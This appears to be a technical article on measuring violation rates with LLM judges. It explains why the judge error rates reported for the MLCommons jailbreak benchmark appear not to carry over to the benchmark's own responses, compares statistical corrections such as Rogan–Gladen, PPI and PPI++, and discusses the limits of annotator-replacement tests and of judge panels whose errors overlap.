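
A judge's error rates may not apply to the responses in the evaluation, even when the labels are right for the definition. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) includes enough figures to check this. The benchmark comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and compares how often models break a safety standard on ordinary and adversarial prompts.

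A group of LLM judges scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats harmful behavior as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation.

The calibration set had 859 responses. Nine reviewers rated the same 40, and their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. The verdict can be more reliable than its components because many disagreements over component scores don't affect it. For example, a reviewer who gives a 0 and another who gives a 1 can both call the response acceptable.

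One reviewer labeled each of the other 819 responses. A reliability of 0.88 on 40 responses is encouraging, but the sample is small, and it can't show whether the remaining labels contain mistakes or reflect how strict one person was. Any such labeling errors are counted as errors by the automated judges.

The judges passed 16.4% of the violating responses (a sensitivity of 83.6%) and flagged 37.9% of the non-violating ones (a specificity of 62.1%). At these error rates, a model that never violated the standard would still have a measured violation rate of 37.9%, and real violations would raise it.

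Yet the benchmark's overall violation rates were 11.08% on ordinary prompts and 18.65% on adversarial prompts. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction gives:

- Ordinary prompts: (0.1108 + 0.621 − 1) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = −59%
- Adversarial prompts: (0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = −42%

These results are impossible, and the gap is too large to be ordinary sampling error, so the judges' error rates must have been different on the benchmark's responses. If the judges still caught 83.6% of violations, they can have wrongly flagged at most 11.1% of acceptable responses to ordinary prompts and 18.7% of acceptable responses to adversarial ones.

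A different mix of responses could explain this, even if the judges treat each type of response the same way in both sets. The calibration responses came from 15 original prompts, all in adversarial form, and 12 models. The benchmark used 264 original prompts and eight models. Suppose the judges never flag a clear refusal but wrongly flag half of all other acceptable responses. They would then wrongly flag 38% of acceptable responses if refusals make up 24% of them, but only 10% if refusals make up 80%.

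Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They argue that comparing each model with a reference model absorbs part of the judges' error, though they acknowledge that the error may vary between models and types of prompt. Even the difference between the two overall rates is hard to interpret, because the measured increase of 7.57 percentage points would become 16.6 points after correction using the published error rates, but 10.3 points if the judges' specificity were actually 90%. Human labels for a random sample of the benchmark's own responses, drawn separately from each type of prompt, would reduce this uncertainty.

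### Correcting the judge's rate with human labels

An evaluator who has such a sample can combine it with the judge's labels in several ways. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips those and directly estimates how far the judge's rate is from the human rate:

PPI estimate = judge's rate on all the responses − (judge's rate on the calibration set − human rate on the calibration set).

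Suppose an automated judge reads 10,000 responses and flags 7.0% of them. People and the judge each label another 500 random responses. Both flag 10, only the judge flags 26, only people flag 2, and neither flags 462. On these 500 responses, the judge's rate is 7.2% and the human rate is 2.4%, so the PPI estimate is 7.0 − (7.2 − 2.4) = 2.2%.

A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it only partly for the judge's labels:

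PPI++ estimate = human rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on all the responses − judge's rate on the calibration set).

The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's labels have nothing to do with people's, λ is close to zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels. Here the best λ is about 0.26. The methods give these results:

| Method | Estimated violation rate | Standard error (points) |
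| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's rate, uncorrected | 7.0% | 0.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.1% | 1.3 |
| PPI | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| Human labels only | 2.4% | 0.7 |
| PPI++ | 2.3% | 0.6 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest standard error but is by far the worst estimate. Rogan–Gladen and PPI also do worse than the 500 human labels alone. PPI++ does slightly better, but the 10,000 judge labels improve the estimate only about as much as 130 extra human labels would.

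The order of the three corrections follows from general results. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also showed that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be in large samples without further assumptions.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) derives when a judge with a Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate of the violation rate than using the same human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can label unlimited responses, both must be at least 85% when half of all responses are violations. By the same formula, both must be at least 98% when the violation rate is 2%. Rare failures are therefore hardest for a judge, but they are also where human labeling is most expensive.

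They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human choices between two chatbots' responses, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six chatbots, and the correction removed most of the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

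These intervals assume that raters agree or have resolved their disagreements. If they haven't, disagreement limits how many human labels a judge can replace. Suppose the calibration set for the population of 1,000 responses has one random vote per response. Unlimited labels from the judge that reproduces the majority would help only as much as adding 29% more human votes. A judge that gave every response's exact flag probability would help as much as adding 64% more. It couldn't do better because it couldn't predict which individual raters would flag a borderline response.

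The corrections also define error by the human labels used for calibration. The majority judge flags 2.0% of the 1,000 responses, which is the correct rate under the majority definition. After calibration against single random raters, both Rogan–Gladen and PPI change this to 6.8%, the graded violation rate. Calibration against majorities of three changes it to 4.9%. Both corrected figures are too high for an evaluator who wants the large-panel majority rate.

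### Calibration sets from somewhere else

Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI overestimates the violation rate when violations are overrepresented in the calibration set. Evaluators often add extra violations to that set so that they can study the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels responses with a true violation rate of 1%. It flags 5.85% of them. In a calibration set where 20% of responses are violations, it flags 22%, which is 2 points too high. PPI subtracts those 2 points from 5.85% and gives 3.85%, almost four times the true rate. Rogan–Gladen gives 1%.

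Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. But the method requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and the MLCommons figures show that they can change a lot. A random sample of the evaluation's own responses, or a targeted sample reweighted to match them, avoids both problems.

Using one model's calibration set for another model is risky too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of that difference were:

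| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected labels favored the wrong model, and the shared correction made this error much worse. The Rogan–Gladen divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. With separate calibration, the Rogan–Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference between them, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

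Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model and the difference between models, and making weaker claims when the number is low or the difference is large. These checks miss some errors. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the checks looked acceptable, but shared Rogan–Gladen calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The opposite approach is to accept a little bias for a steadier estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the violation rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. A version that first groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up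 to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

### Can a judge take a rater's place?

Some evaluators ask only whether the judge is at least as good as the person it would replace. *Annotation Alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the human raters of the DICES-350 conversations. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median rater. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but people still use the same comparison to argue for newer judges.

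Beating the median rater is easier than it sounds, because one person's vote is a noisy estimate of the average. In the 1,000-response example, a typical rater's votes correlate at 0.62 with the flag probabilities. The judge that reproduces the large-panel majority correlates at 0.76, even though it passes all 80 responses to which 40% of people object. GPT-4 also failed to predict which conversations one demographic group would find more unsafe than another group would. A diverse panel can measure those differences directly.

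The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, makes the comparison more formal. It works roughly as follows:

1. Leave out one rater, and compare that rater's label and the judge's label with the labels of the remaining raters.
2. Record which of the two is closer to the rest of the panel on each item. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. Test whether the judge's success rate is higher than the rater's success rate minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
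4. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test is attractive for subjective questions because it doesn't require a reference label and needs only a modest set of items and at least three raters. But a useless judge can pass it when violations are rare.

Suppose three raters label the 1,000 responses and the judge is a program that never flags anything. When any one rater is left out, the program and that rater tie on about 951 responses. The program is closer to the other two raters on 29, where only the left-out rater flagged the response, and the left-out rater is closer on 20, where all three flagged it. Counting ties as successes for both, the program succeeds on 980 responses and the rater on 971, so the program would pass the test even with a small allowance.

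Testing only the responses that somebody flagged doesn't help, because that set still includes the 29 responses and the 20 plainly bad ones. The evaluator needs a separate test on responses that experts consider violations. On the 20 plainly bad responses, the left-out rater would be closer to the panel about 15 times, and the program would almost never be closer.

A judge that passes on both sets can reasonably replace one vote on a panel. Replacing the whole panel with copies of that judge would remove the differences in view that give some idea of how contested a response is. Any disagreement between the copies would show only that the judge is inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges can give the same output different ratings on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every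 time.

### Panels of judges that make the same mistakes

A panel of several different models is an imperfect substitute for a panel of human raters because the models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar among models with the same developer or architecture, and among more accurate models even when they came from different developers. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel less diverse.

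The judges' errors also overlapped in Fiedler's biology results. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B come from different companies, but both judged Gemma 3's answers much less reliably than Qwen's. Their uncorrected labels put the better model behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Averaging the two judges would have made the estimate more stable, but the better model would still have ranked behind.

As with human panels, a majority vote removes only the mistakes that judges don't share. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 10% of safe responses, and half of each judge's mistakes come from a shared habit. The majority then wrongly flags 5.8% of safe responses, compared with 2.8% if all the mistakes were independent. Adding more judges with the same habit cannot bring the figure below 5%.

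The evaluator can't find the shared habit by sending only disputed responses to people, because the judges all agree on the responses the habit affects. People also have to label some responses on which every judge agreed, including some that every judge passed. If 98% of the responses are unanimous passes and one in every 200 of those contains a violation, those misses alone make the measured violation rate about half a percentage point too low. That would be a large error for a model with a measured rate of 1%. A random sample of 200 unanimous passes would contain no such violation 37% of the time.
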